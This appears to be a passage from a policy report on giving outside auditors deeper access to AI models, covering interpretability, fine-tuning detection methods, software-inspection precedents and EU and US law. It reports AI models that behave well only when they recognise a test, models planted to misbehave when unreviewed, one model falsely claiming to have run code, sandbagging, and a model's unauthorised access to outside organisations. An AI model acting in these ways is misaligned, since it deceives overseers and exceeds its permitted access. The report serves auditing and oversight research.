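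Nanda gives several reasons to doubt the tools. A model can spread one feature across many neurons, and the tools miss some of them. Researchers have no known correct answer to check an explanation against. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb as well as some clean structure, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools can't read. Ruling out deception is harder still, because nobody knows whether understanding 99 per cent of a model would be enough. One commenter on the post thought that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny part of a model it covered.

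He is more hopeful that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment than that it can rule it out. If he is right, a white-box report that finds no misalignment will remain weak evidence for a long time.

But Nanda thinks black-box methods have equally deep problems, since models can recognise tests, and that neither approach will be highly reliable for systems far more capable than people. He recommends combining imperfect methods rather than relying on black-box ones alone, because even a weak method helps if it catches flaws the others miss. For example, if black-box methods catch 30 per cent of serious flaws, adding an internal method that catches only 21 per cent by itself would raise the total to about 45 per cent, as long as the two methods' misses are unrelated.

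Nanda's team has since moved towards simpler methods. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex techniques. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised Nanda as thinking that the field's most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking, was "probably dead".

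Marks thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already. If so, auditors can find out whether it will be useful by trying today's tools on real models. This weakens the sceptic's implied case that developers should wait until the tools mature before opening their models.

Auditors also have to convince people who weren't involved in the audit. Another commenter on Nanda's post doubted that evidence from a model's internals could persuade others that the model was deceptive. Auditors can partly address this by treating an internal finding as a lead and then looking for behaviour that anyone can reproduce.

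### Methods that need no interpretation

The sceptic's argument is weakest where it claims that interpretability is the main benefit of white-box access. An auditor who uses gradient-guided search to find an input that makes the model fail doesn't have to explain the failure, because the developer can confirm it by running the input again. Fine-tuning doesn't require an explanation either, and it was the most effective method in the UK institute's sandbagging game, where the blue team distrusted its probes.

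Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested whether fine-tuning can also expose a hidden behaviour. They expected a model that already has the behaviour to relearn it easily. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, letting only a small random share of the trainable weights change. The auditor then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts, and divides this by the score the model reaches when all the trainable weights can change. A model without the behaviour should have a lower ratio.

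Kane and colleagues tested five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers from each model per attack, failed to distinguish them from clean versions. When the researchers let 5 per cent of the weights change, each flawed model learned the misbehaviour faster and showed it more broadly than its clean counterpart did.

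They also tried the method on a flaw that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Other researchers had found this behaviour only through a large automated search for prompts. With 5 per cent of the trainable weights free, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had triggered.

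The method has serious limits. The auditor has to suspect the behaviour in advance and write examples of it, and the result doesn't reveal what triggers it. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a flaw. But the method weakens the sceptic's case, because on the first set of models prompting failed and fine-tuning succeeded without anyone interpreting an activation. Kane and colleagues think existing fine-tuning interfaces could support the method after some changes. The auditor would need a setting that freezes a random share of the weights, but wouldn't need to see the weights.

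### What the alternatives cost and what they can replace

Some costs of access are certain, such as staff time and engineering, while the risk of theft or leaks depends on the kind of access. If an arrangement added a one-in-10,000 chance of losing a model worth $1 billion, the expected loss would be $100,000. The sceptic's alternatives also carry risks, because documents about training can reveal methods that a rival would value more than one layer of activations from an auditor's own prompts.

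How well extra queries can replace internal access depends on what is being audited. Extra queries helped more than internal access in the fairness audits that Goyal and colleagues simulated, but not in lie detection. Lie-detecting probes trained on 3,000 labelled replies without activations scored an average AUROC of 0.90 across four language models. With one layer of activations, they scored 0.92 when trained on 100 replies and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. The best results needed both many replies and internal access, at least for the kind of lie the probes were trained on.

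Auditors often lack more basic things than activations, as the sceptic says. Goyal and colleagues point out that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Querying that model would probably have helped them more than reading another model's activations. An auditor with three working days should also ask for more time before asking for gradients. These are good reasons to ask for basic access first, but not to refuse deeper access to an auditor who already has basic access.

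### An illustrative calculation

As an invented example, suppose 2 per cent of models have a serious flaw, and internal access raises the share of these flaws that audits catch from 30 to 45 per cent. Of 1,000 models audited, 20 would be flawed, and access would raise the number caught from six to nine. Access is worth its cost if the harm avoided by catching those three additional models exceeds the extra cost of all 1,000 audits.

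If access adds $1 million to the cost of an audit, each catch has to prevent more than about $333 million of harm to justify the expense. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Extra flawed models caught per 1,000 audits | Harm each catch must avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | $333 million |
| 0.2% of models are flawed | 0.3 | $3.3 billion |
| 10% of models are flawed | 15 | $67 million |
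| Access raises detection only to 35% | 1 | $1 billion |
| Access raises detection to 60% | 6 | $167 million |
| Access costs $100,000 per audit | 3 | $33 million |
| Developers fix only half the flaws that auditors find | 3 | $667 million |

Access is therefore easiest to justify for models that could do enormous harm, and hard to justify for a routine update to a low-risk product. A gain of 15 percentage points may also be too high an estimate, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which did well when tested alone could fail to help an AI investigator.

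False alarms weaken the case for access. Suppose access raises the share of sound models that auditors wrongly flag from 1 to 4 per cent, adding about 29 false alarms per 1,000 audits. If each one delays a release at a cost of $5 million, that adds an average of $147,000 per audit, and each extra catch has to avoid $382 million of harm to justify access, instead of $333 million. If each delay costs $50 million, each extra catch has to avoid about $820 million. Access would also raise the number of alarms per 1,000 audits from about 16 to about 48, but the number of real ones only from six to nine, and developers might start to ignore alarms.

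Auditors could cause fewer needless delays by first confirming each alarm with a reproducible failure. But they would then dismiss some real flaws, because a method like limited-parameter fine-tuning can detect a behavior without finding what triggers it.

The calculation also compares access with doing nothing, while the sceptic wants to spend the money on something else. If spending another $1 million on queries and time raised detection from 30 to 40 per cent, access would catch only one more flawed model per 1,000 than that spending would. Even a modest risk of theft could then outweigh the gain.

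### Practising on open models

The benefits of internal access include what auditors learn from one audit and use in the next. Auditors can't develop methods for models they are never allowed to study. Before trusting a probe, an auditor has to choose a layer, collect examples and measure how often the probe is wrong. If only the developer's staff can do this, outsiders will have to rely on the developer's claims about which tools work.

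Open-weight models are a partial substitute, since anyone can download the weights and run any experiment. Much of the public evidence comes from them. Smith and colleagues used a model with 9 billion weights, Kane and colleagues used models with 8 to 35 billion, and Goyal and colleagues used models with up to 72 billion. Open models are good enough to show that a method fails, to train auditors, and to let other researchers repeat the work.

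They are less useful for showing that a method works on a particular closed model. Settings tuned on one model may be wrong for another, as the differences between Goyal and colleagues' four models suggest. Kane and colleagues often needed to compare a model with a similar one that lacked the habit. For a closed model, the most natural comparison is an earlier version, which an auditor could get only from the developer. Commercial models may also differ from research models in a way that strengthens the case for access. One reply to Nanda suggested that companies train their models so heavily to produce friendly-seeming text that the internals could be much more faithful than the text.

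Building interfaces and training staff also take time, so if developers start only when the tools are mature, auditors will have to wait again. Brundage and colleagues consider their two highest assurance levels, the third and fourth, not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but they want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research on them now. They also want the leading companies to pilot the third level and later the fourth.

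The sparse autoencoder results suggest that building too much around one technique is risky, since Smith and colleagues suspect that the field over-invested in it. An interface for probes, fine-tuning and gradient-guided search would be safer, because those methods already work to some degree and later tools will probably need the same operations. A developer could try the interface first on a model it is about to retire, whose weights are worth less to a thief. The developer would already know many of that model's flaws, so it could count how many the auditors found with and without internal access, and replace the invented figures of 30 and 45 per cent with measurements.

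## How regulators and courts have inspected other proprietary software

Outsiders have inspected proprietary software in casinos, cars, telephone networks and criminal courts. Each time, a company wanted to protect its code, and someone else had reason to check its claims about how the code behaved. The arrangements they reached could guide AI audits, but most concern source code, the instructions that programmers write, while a language model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights.

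### Gambling machines

Gambling regulators have a slot machine's source code reviewed before the machine reaches a casino, because players can't tell from a losing streak whether it is rigged. The regulator's own laboratory or a private one it has approved does the review. The laboratory can record the approved program's hash, or digital fingerprint, and an inspector can later compare it with the hash of the program in a machine on the casino floor.

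Reading the code is useful because the events that matter most are rare. If a slot machine has five reels with 32 positions each, and pays the jackpot only when every reel stops at one particular position, the odds are one in 32⁵, or about one in 33.6 million. An inspector who only played the machine would need about 100 million plays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one jackpot. An inspector with the code can calculate the odds after checking that every position is equally likely.

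AI auditors could copy the hash check almost unchanged, because a weights file can be hashed too. The review is much harder to copy, because a laboratory can work out a slot machine's payout frequency from its code, but there is no way to calculate from a model's weights how often it will help someone build a weapon.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators used to test a car's emissions by running it in a laboratory on a set of rollers called a dynamometer. Volkswagen's software kept emissions low only during that test. Testers exposed the difference without needing the code, by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving and getting much higher readings than the laboratory had. This black-box method worked because the testers changed the conditions.

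Road tests could not explain how cars weakened their emission controls outside official tests. Contag, Li and colleagues found out in *How They Did It* (2017) by analysing the software in the engine's control unit, a method that could also cover far more cars than road tests. They examined about 900 versions of the software and found a potential defeat device, the code that weakens the controls, in more than 400 of them, according to CarNewsCafe's *International Team Reveals Mechanisms of VW, Fiat Software Emissions Defeat Codes*. Fiat's crude version for the 500X ran the emission controls for only the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about as long as many official tests last.

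Supporters of code inspection and supporters of outside testing can both cite the Volkswagen emissions case. In UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said that dynamometer testing "is just not enough anymore". That could be a reason to read the code or to test cars on more roads. *VW defeat devices*, from the clean-transport research group ICCT, describes a seven-step method for detecting suspicious software through vehicle tests alone.

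A discrepancy doesn't prove that a carmaker broke the law, however. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments road-tested almost 150 diesel models, and about 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to a University of Michigan article. Many of the carmakers had not hidden their devices and claimed the devices were exempt, since the rules permit weaker controls in some driving conditions. To judge such a claim, a regulator has to know what the software responds to and why. US rules require manufacturers applying for approval to list every such device, justify it and state what it senses (ICCT, 2016).

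Even an honest AI developer could not compile such a list for its model, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch deliberately. AI auditors also have no real equivalent of a road test, though records of the model's ordinary use come closest. Researchers could study Volkswagen's code without the company's help because every car contains a copy, but the weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers.

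### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

When Britain allowed the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to supply equipment for British telephone networks, it wanted to know how safe the equipment was. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined Huawei's products and held their source code. The centre belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The oversight board reports each year to the government's National Security Adviser. In general, all the centre's staff must hold Developed Vetting, the most thorough British security clearance, according to a passage of the report quoted in The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019).

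The board's reports were harsh, even though Huawei owned the building. In 2019 the board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). In its next report, the board discussed a flaw of "national significance" and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its plan to fix the underlying defects, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*. Inspectors with years of access could document the problems but could not make Huawei solve them, and the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) found no overall improvement over the previous year.

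The reviewers also had trouble confirming that the source code they read was the code in use. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file that the equipment runs, and two translations of the same code can differ, for instance because the compiler records the time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted Huawei's products to have repeatable builds, which produce the same binary every time. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* explains that the evaluation centre could then routinely show that the binary in a British network matched the one it could build from the source code it held. Without that match, finding no problems in the source code is weak evidence that the equipment has none. The 2021 report recorded progress on this problem.

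AI auditors can partly avoid this problem, since the weights file they inspect can be the same one the developer's servers load. But an auditor who has read the training code and data would still have trouble confirming that they produced those weights. Checking would mean paying to train the model again, and a second run would probably give different weights.

The Shape of Code raises the possibility, without giving evidence, that the centre's real purpose was to find flaws that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could use for spying. An AI developer might have a similar worry about a government institute that collects working jailbreaks.

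### The breath test in *State v. Chun*

Criminal defendants have a stronger claim to inspect software than most auditors do, because its output can help to convict them. In New Jersey, twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine made by Draeger. According to the state Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), a retired judge appointed to hear the evidence proposed a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it. Draeger still refused to disclose its source code. The judge relied instead on tests with samples of known alcohol content and found the machine generally reliable.

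The Supreme Court saw considerable merit in the argument that a machine that reads known samples correctly is reliable, however it works. But the defendants' constitutional rights were at stake, so once Draeger had joined the case, the court sent the case back for a review of the code. To protect Draeger's secrets, the court wanted the review done by an independent software company that both sides accepted. They couldn't agree on one, so each side hired its own.

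The review exposed a real error. The Alcotest measures each breath sample in two ways, with infrared light and with a fuel cell. If the first two samples disagree too much, it takes a third, which makes six readings. The programmer had reserved memory for only four, so the program corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second sample. These invented readings show how that could matter:

| Sample | Infrared | Fuel cell |
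| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.081 |

The machine should report the lowest acceptable reading and drop the third decimal, which gives 0.07. When it omits the second fuel-cell reading, the lowest is 0.081, so it reports 0.08, the legal limit. The court thought as many as 5 per cent of people tested might ordinarily need a third sample. Tests on known samples had not revealed the error, presumably because such samples rarely produce the disagreement that triggers a third sample. The machine printed all six readings correctly, so the court could order the state to recalculate the affected results.

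The independent experts on both sides also did not recognise that the software raises the fuel-cell reading when the cell is ageing, by up to a quarter of the gap between the two measurements. Although they could read the code, they learned of this step only from the Draeger programmer who wrote it. The court considered the step scientifically sound, though it undercut Draeger's marketing claim that the two measurements were independent.

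The court approved the Alcotest on several conditions. Only Draeger could change the source code, every report had to print the software version, and the state had to give public notice of revisions. In 2013, defendants complained that the state had not revised the software as ordered, but the court upheld the machine again, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* records that the state had to return to court about a replacement when the manufacturer discontinued that model. AI developers replace their models far more often, so approval of one version would soon be out of date.

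Approving the software also didn't ensure that the police used it properly. A state police sergeant skipped required calibration steps, which undermined more than 20,000 drunk-driving cases, according to a law firm's *Over 20,000 DWI Charges Undermined by Alcotest, NJ Supreme Court Rules*.

### DNA software in *State v. Pickett*

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) describes a dispute over whether the defence could see the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police recovered a revolver and a ski mask. Some of the DNA on them was too scarce or too mixed for traditional analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele. The program compares the probability that a suspect contributed to a sample with the probability that an unrelated person did.

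The company offered to let a defence expert view the code on its own computer, under supervision and on camera, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million penalty for breaching the terms. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, described the code as "step-by-step human-readable instructions" and estimated that reading its 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The defence's expert objected that he could not run the program under these terms.

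The appeals court agreed that the terms prevented a meaningful review, citing Perlin's own estimate. It ordered disclosure under a protective order and left the details to the trial judge. It gave as an example a federal court's model order for patent cases, which lets reviewers print parts of the code and contains no automatic fine. Defendants in later cases must still show a particular need for the code. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021).

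The court was not satisfied with the 36 validation studies of TrueAllele. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those. The court also reasoned that testers can check a breath test against a blood sample, but a DNA probability ratio has no known true value to check against, so examining the code was the closest substitute. AI auditors have a similar difficulty with deception, because nobody has an independent measure of what a commercial model is hiding.

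Two other DNA programs influenced the decision. New York City had used one of them, FST, in thousands of prosecutions before a code review found an undocumented step that left some of the DNA data out of the calculation and tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The city stopped using FST. The program had passed validation studies, so the flaw is the best evidence in the opinion for reading code.

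The court also cited errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, but that example is weaker. In a reply to the ruling, STRmix (2021) wrote that code review had found none of the program's 14 known errors. Three were found because results looked odd, and the other eleven by separately recalculating intermediate results. Outsiders had inspected the code three times and missed errors. STRmix's developers have an interest in making this argument, but the court accepted that testing had detected the errors first.

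Checking a program's intermediate results is more like white-box work on a language model than reading its code is, because activations are intermediate results too. Unlike a DNA program's intermediate results, though, activations have no correct values that someone can calculate separately.

### Safeguards the cases share

Volkswagen's code was studied without the company's cooperation. In the other cases, the inspectors and companies used or proposed much the same safeguards.

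| Safeguard | Examples | Equivalent for an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified copy | Hash checks in casinos, repeatable builds for Huawei, the software version on each Alcotest report | A hash of the weights, compared with the weights that serve customers |
| Cleared inspectors | Developed Vetting in Banbury; in *Pickett*, a proposed ban on experts with a stake in rival software | Security screening, and waiting periods between companies |
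| Controlled premises | Huawei's centre; a stand-alone computer for the TrueAllele code | The developer's own offices and devices, or a secure enclave |
| Penalties for disclosure | Civil and criminal sanctions in the order that Pickett's lawyers proposed | Mostly contract terms |

AI companies and their evaluators already use several of these practices, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood. In court, however, a judge can set the terms in a protective order, punish a breach, and stop a company from withdrawing its code because it dislikes the findings. An AI evaluator usually negotiates the terms with the company it is auditing, unless a law gives it a right to access.

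These companies also had more to lose by refusing. The judge in *Chun* concluded that he could draw an adverse inference about the Alcotest's reliability from Draeger's refusal, and Draeger later joined the case. Few AI developers face an equivalent penalty for refusing white-box access.

### Source code and weights

The Alcotest error was in a few lines that anyone who knew the programming language could find, explain and correct. One part of the program reserved space for four numbers, and another part stored six in it. Programmers write source code for other programmers to maintain, so even messy code has names, comments and a structure that follows the designer's reasoning.

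Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so they lack the names and comments that help people read source code. Reading the 70 billion weights of Llama 70B at one number per second would take more than 2,200 years and would not show what the model does.

| | Source code | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | People write it | Training sets the numbers |
| How inspectors study it | They read it, then run it to check | They run it, probe it, change it and fine-tune it |
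| What a fault looks like | Often a few lines someone can point to | Usually a pattern across many numbers |
| How a developer repairs it | Rewrites the lines and tests again | Usually trains further, which may change other behaviour |
| What a reviewer can compare it with | Specifications, design documents, bug reports | Few written specifications, mostly about behaviour |

These precedents therefore support outside-the-box access more directly than white-box access. People wrote an AI developer's training code, reward rules, safety filters, test reports and incident logs for other people to read. In *Pickett*, the court ordered the company to hand over equivalent documents with its code, including bug reports, change logs and design records. Reading how a developer rewarded its model is also more like reading the Alcotest's program than examining the model's weights is.

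The most useful precedent for access to model weights is the court's finding in *Pickett* that looking at a program is not enough if the reviewer can't run it. An auditor needs to compute with the weights to use probes, gradients and fine-tuning, and would learn almost nothing from only viewing them on a screen.

The safeguards would have to change too. Limiting reviewers to handwritten notes might protect an algorithm that fits on a page, but it's unnecessary for weights, because nobody can copy 70 billion numbers by hand. AI developers protect weights by controlling what the auditor's software can send out.

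## What laws and codes let auditors and regulators demand

A law that grants access has to specify who may demand it, what they may see, and what has to happen first. The European Union's AI Act specifies all three more fully than any American law on advanced AI, but it gives most of its access rights to public authorities, so a private auditor usually still needs a contract.

### Who can demand what under the AI Act

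The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The table gives the high-risk rules as adopted in 2024.

| Provision | Who may demand access | To what | On what condition |
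| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 91 | The Commission | Documents the Act requires of general-purpose model providers, and other information needed to check compliance | The request gives its legal basis and purpose |
| Article 92 | The Commission, or experts it appoints | A general-purpose model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | Article 91 information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk |
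| Article 74(13) | A national market surveillance authority | The source code of a high-risk system | The code is necessary, and tests and documents did not settle the question |
| Annex VII | A notified body, an organisation authorised to certify products | The trained model in a high-risk system, including its parameters | All other reasonable means have failed |

Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

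Annex VII is the only one of the four provisions that names parameters, which include a model's weights. It applies to few systems, because most providers of high-risk systems may certify their own compliance. The main exception is biometric software, such as facial recognition, when the provider has not followed official standards. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and biometrics, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

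### How far the Commission can look inside a model

The important power over the leading language models comes from Article 92. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. Its request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. The fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

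The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, access to the servers hosting the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. That last phrase presumably covers reading activations and steering. The access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have, so the Commission can demand full white-box access if that is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

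Article 92 appears broad enough to cover model weights, because it allows "further appropriate technical means and tools" and gives source code as only one example. A provider might still object that the article doesn't mention weights and that a regulation made under the Act can't go further than the Act does. If a provider brought that objection to court, EU judges would have to decide.

The regulation also addresses some of evaluators' practical complaints. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the interface. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would allow only 20,000 in 20 business days, a third of what an auditor needed to find the toy network's hidden flaw by random sampling. It can also order the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential.

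The logging rule addresses the mutual privacy problem, but the provider loses the records it would use to notice someone copying the weights. The Commission also has to trust that logging is off, unless the test runs in something like a secure enclave.

If the AI Office suspected that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it would probably start with an Article 91 request for the provider's own measurements of evaluation awareness. If the reply contained only a summary, the Office could consult the Board and issue an access decision. The decision might require activations from several layers, permission to alter them, 5,000 queries a day and no logging for 30 days. The Office could then run the kind of steering experiment that Anthropic ran on its own models and check for overlap with refusal.

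### Experts the Commission can appoint

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work, so a private evaluator can get access by being appointed. It can invite applications, keep a standing list, or choose directly from the Act's scientific panel. To judge an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert had contracts with the provider or any other provider during at least the previous 12 months.

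That criterion could count against the most experienced organisations, including the four that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but doesn't automatically disqualify organisations that have them. A strict reading would leave only academics, government institutes and evaluators who have never worked inside a leading company, while a loose one would let a company's contractor evaluate its competitors, or the company itself.

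Providers can give reasons for objecting to an expert, but the Commission makes the appointment. Experts must maintain security measures and protect business secrets. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to request only data strictly necessary to assess the risk, protect that data, and delete it when they no longer need it. The regulation applies the same limits to experts, so a provider can fairly argue against handing over a copy of the weights if an interface would be enough.

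### What the Code of Practice promises outside evaluators

The EU AI Act gives private auditors no general right to examine general-purpose models. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires very large online platforms to give their auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The nearest equivalent for AI models is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

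In Appendix 3.4 of the Code's safety chapter, signatories promise the teams that evaluate a model adequate access, which may include activations, gradients and logits where appropriate. Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluations, with adequate access, information and time. A signatory can skip these external evaluations if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the signatory searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

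The word "appropriate" is hard to interpret. Under the Code, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, it can mean best practice, the state of the art, or "other more innovative processes", and they proposed their levels AL1 to AL3 as a reading of those three standards. The Code doesn't specify when an evaluator needs activations and when text is enough, so a company could let an outside evaluator only query the model and claim to comply. The evaluator could not sue for more access, though the Commission could question the company's compliance.

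*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, treats external testing as a duty for all highly capable models, and told reporters that the Act requires their providers to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate and attack-test such models, but a recital (part of the Act's explanatory introduction) allows for internal or independent external testing, so Meta could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

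### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of these models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is probably wrong, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

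Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data summaries. The other covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety requests.

In October, the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), connects the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

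On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Inspecting the agents' records might uncover incidents that a company hasn't noticed, which an information request can't do.

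All of this falls under Article 91, which covers requests for information. None of these accounts describes an Article 92 decision ordering a company to open a model. Virkkunen told ECO that information requests always come first and that the Commission can also open investigations. This is the ordinary legal sequence, since insufficient information is one of the grounds for an evaluation.

Staffing and US export controls also limit the AI Office. It employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and they have many other duties. The article also reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, following US export control orders. Fines give American companies a reason to cooperate, but the EU can't use them to lift US export controls.

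#### Models that are not yet on the market

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that, because of this exemption, experts doubt the Act covers the summer's incidents, which happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament have made a similar complaint about gaps in the law. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in The New Indian Express, said that the law applies from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

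On Regnier's reading, the Commission could look at an unreleased model after it had escaped and done damage in Europe. That reading would not cover unreleased models that had caused no incident, which are the ones embedded evaluators most want to examine. A provider could voluntarily give an outsider access to such a model, but the Commission might have trouble compelling the provider to do so.

### American state laws

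California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but gives auditors no right to query a model or read its activations. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and use third parties. When they release a model, they must also report how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that no outsider tested the model. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

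SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. This is stricter than the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot, which did not let METR and Redwood disclose redactions.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger this duty. The law also protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to private evaluators.

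In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public, according to the BBC's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face attack* (2026). A lawsuit could force OpenAI to disclose more than SB 53 does, because each side can demand evidence from the other and a judge can order disclosure under a protective order, as the New Jersey court did with TrueAllele.

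New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. It requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. Like SB 53, it leaves access to the model's internals to be settled by contract.

Two other California proposals, both introduced in 2025, deal with who does the checking:

- SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. The private organisations would have worked out how to audit, so the depth of access would have depended on their rules.
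- AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with duties for the auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. It would have regulated the auditor's conduct without entitling the auditor to see more of the model.

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, shows that a mandatory audit can work without internal access. Under its rules, the auditor calculates how often a tool selects or favourably scores people of each sex and ethnic group, which takes only the tool's past results. This fits Goyal and colleagues' experiments, in which additional data helped fairness audits more than access to internals did.

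A law that required audits for deception or dangerous capabilities without specifying the auditor's access would work less well than one that specified it. Developers would have a reason to hire the auditor who asked for the least access, and a report based only on queries would satisfy the law as well as one based on fine-tuning. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills in the United States would require audits of the leading AI companies. Whether such a law would improve on current practice depends heavily on what access it gives auditors.

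### Agreements that companies can leave

Government institutes in the United States and Britain test models with the companies' voluntary agreement. In August 2024, the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements gave it earlier access than customers get, but no legal power to demand activations or gradients.

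Companies may prefer this arrangement to the Commission's. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have favoured evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory power. A company can show the institute a weakness without handing evidence to the authority that might fine it. The company can also refuse a request, so the institute's access depends on the company's goodwill.

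The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Under it, companies pledge to use an outside auditor, but an audit of almost any depth fulfils the pledge.

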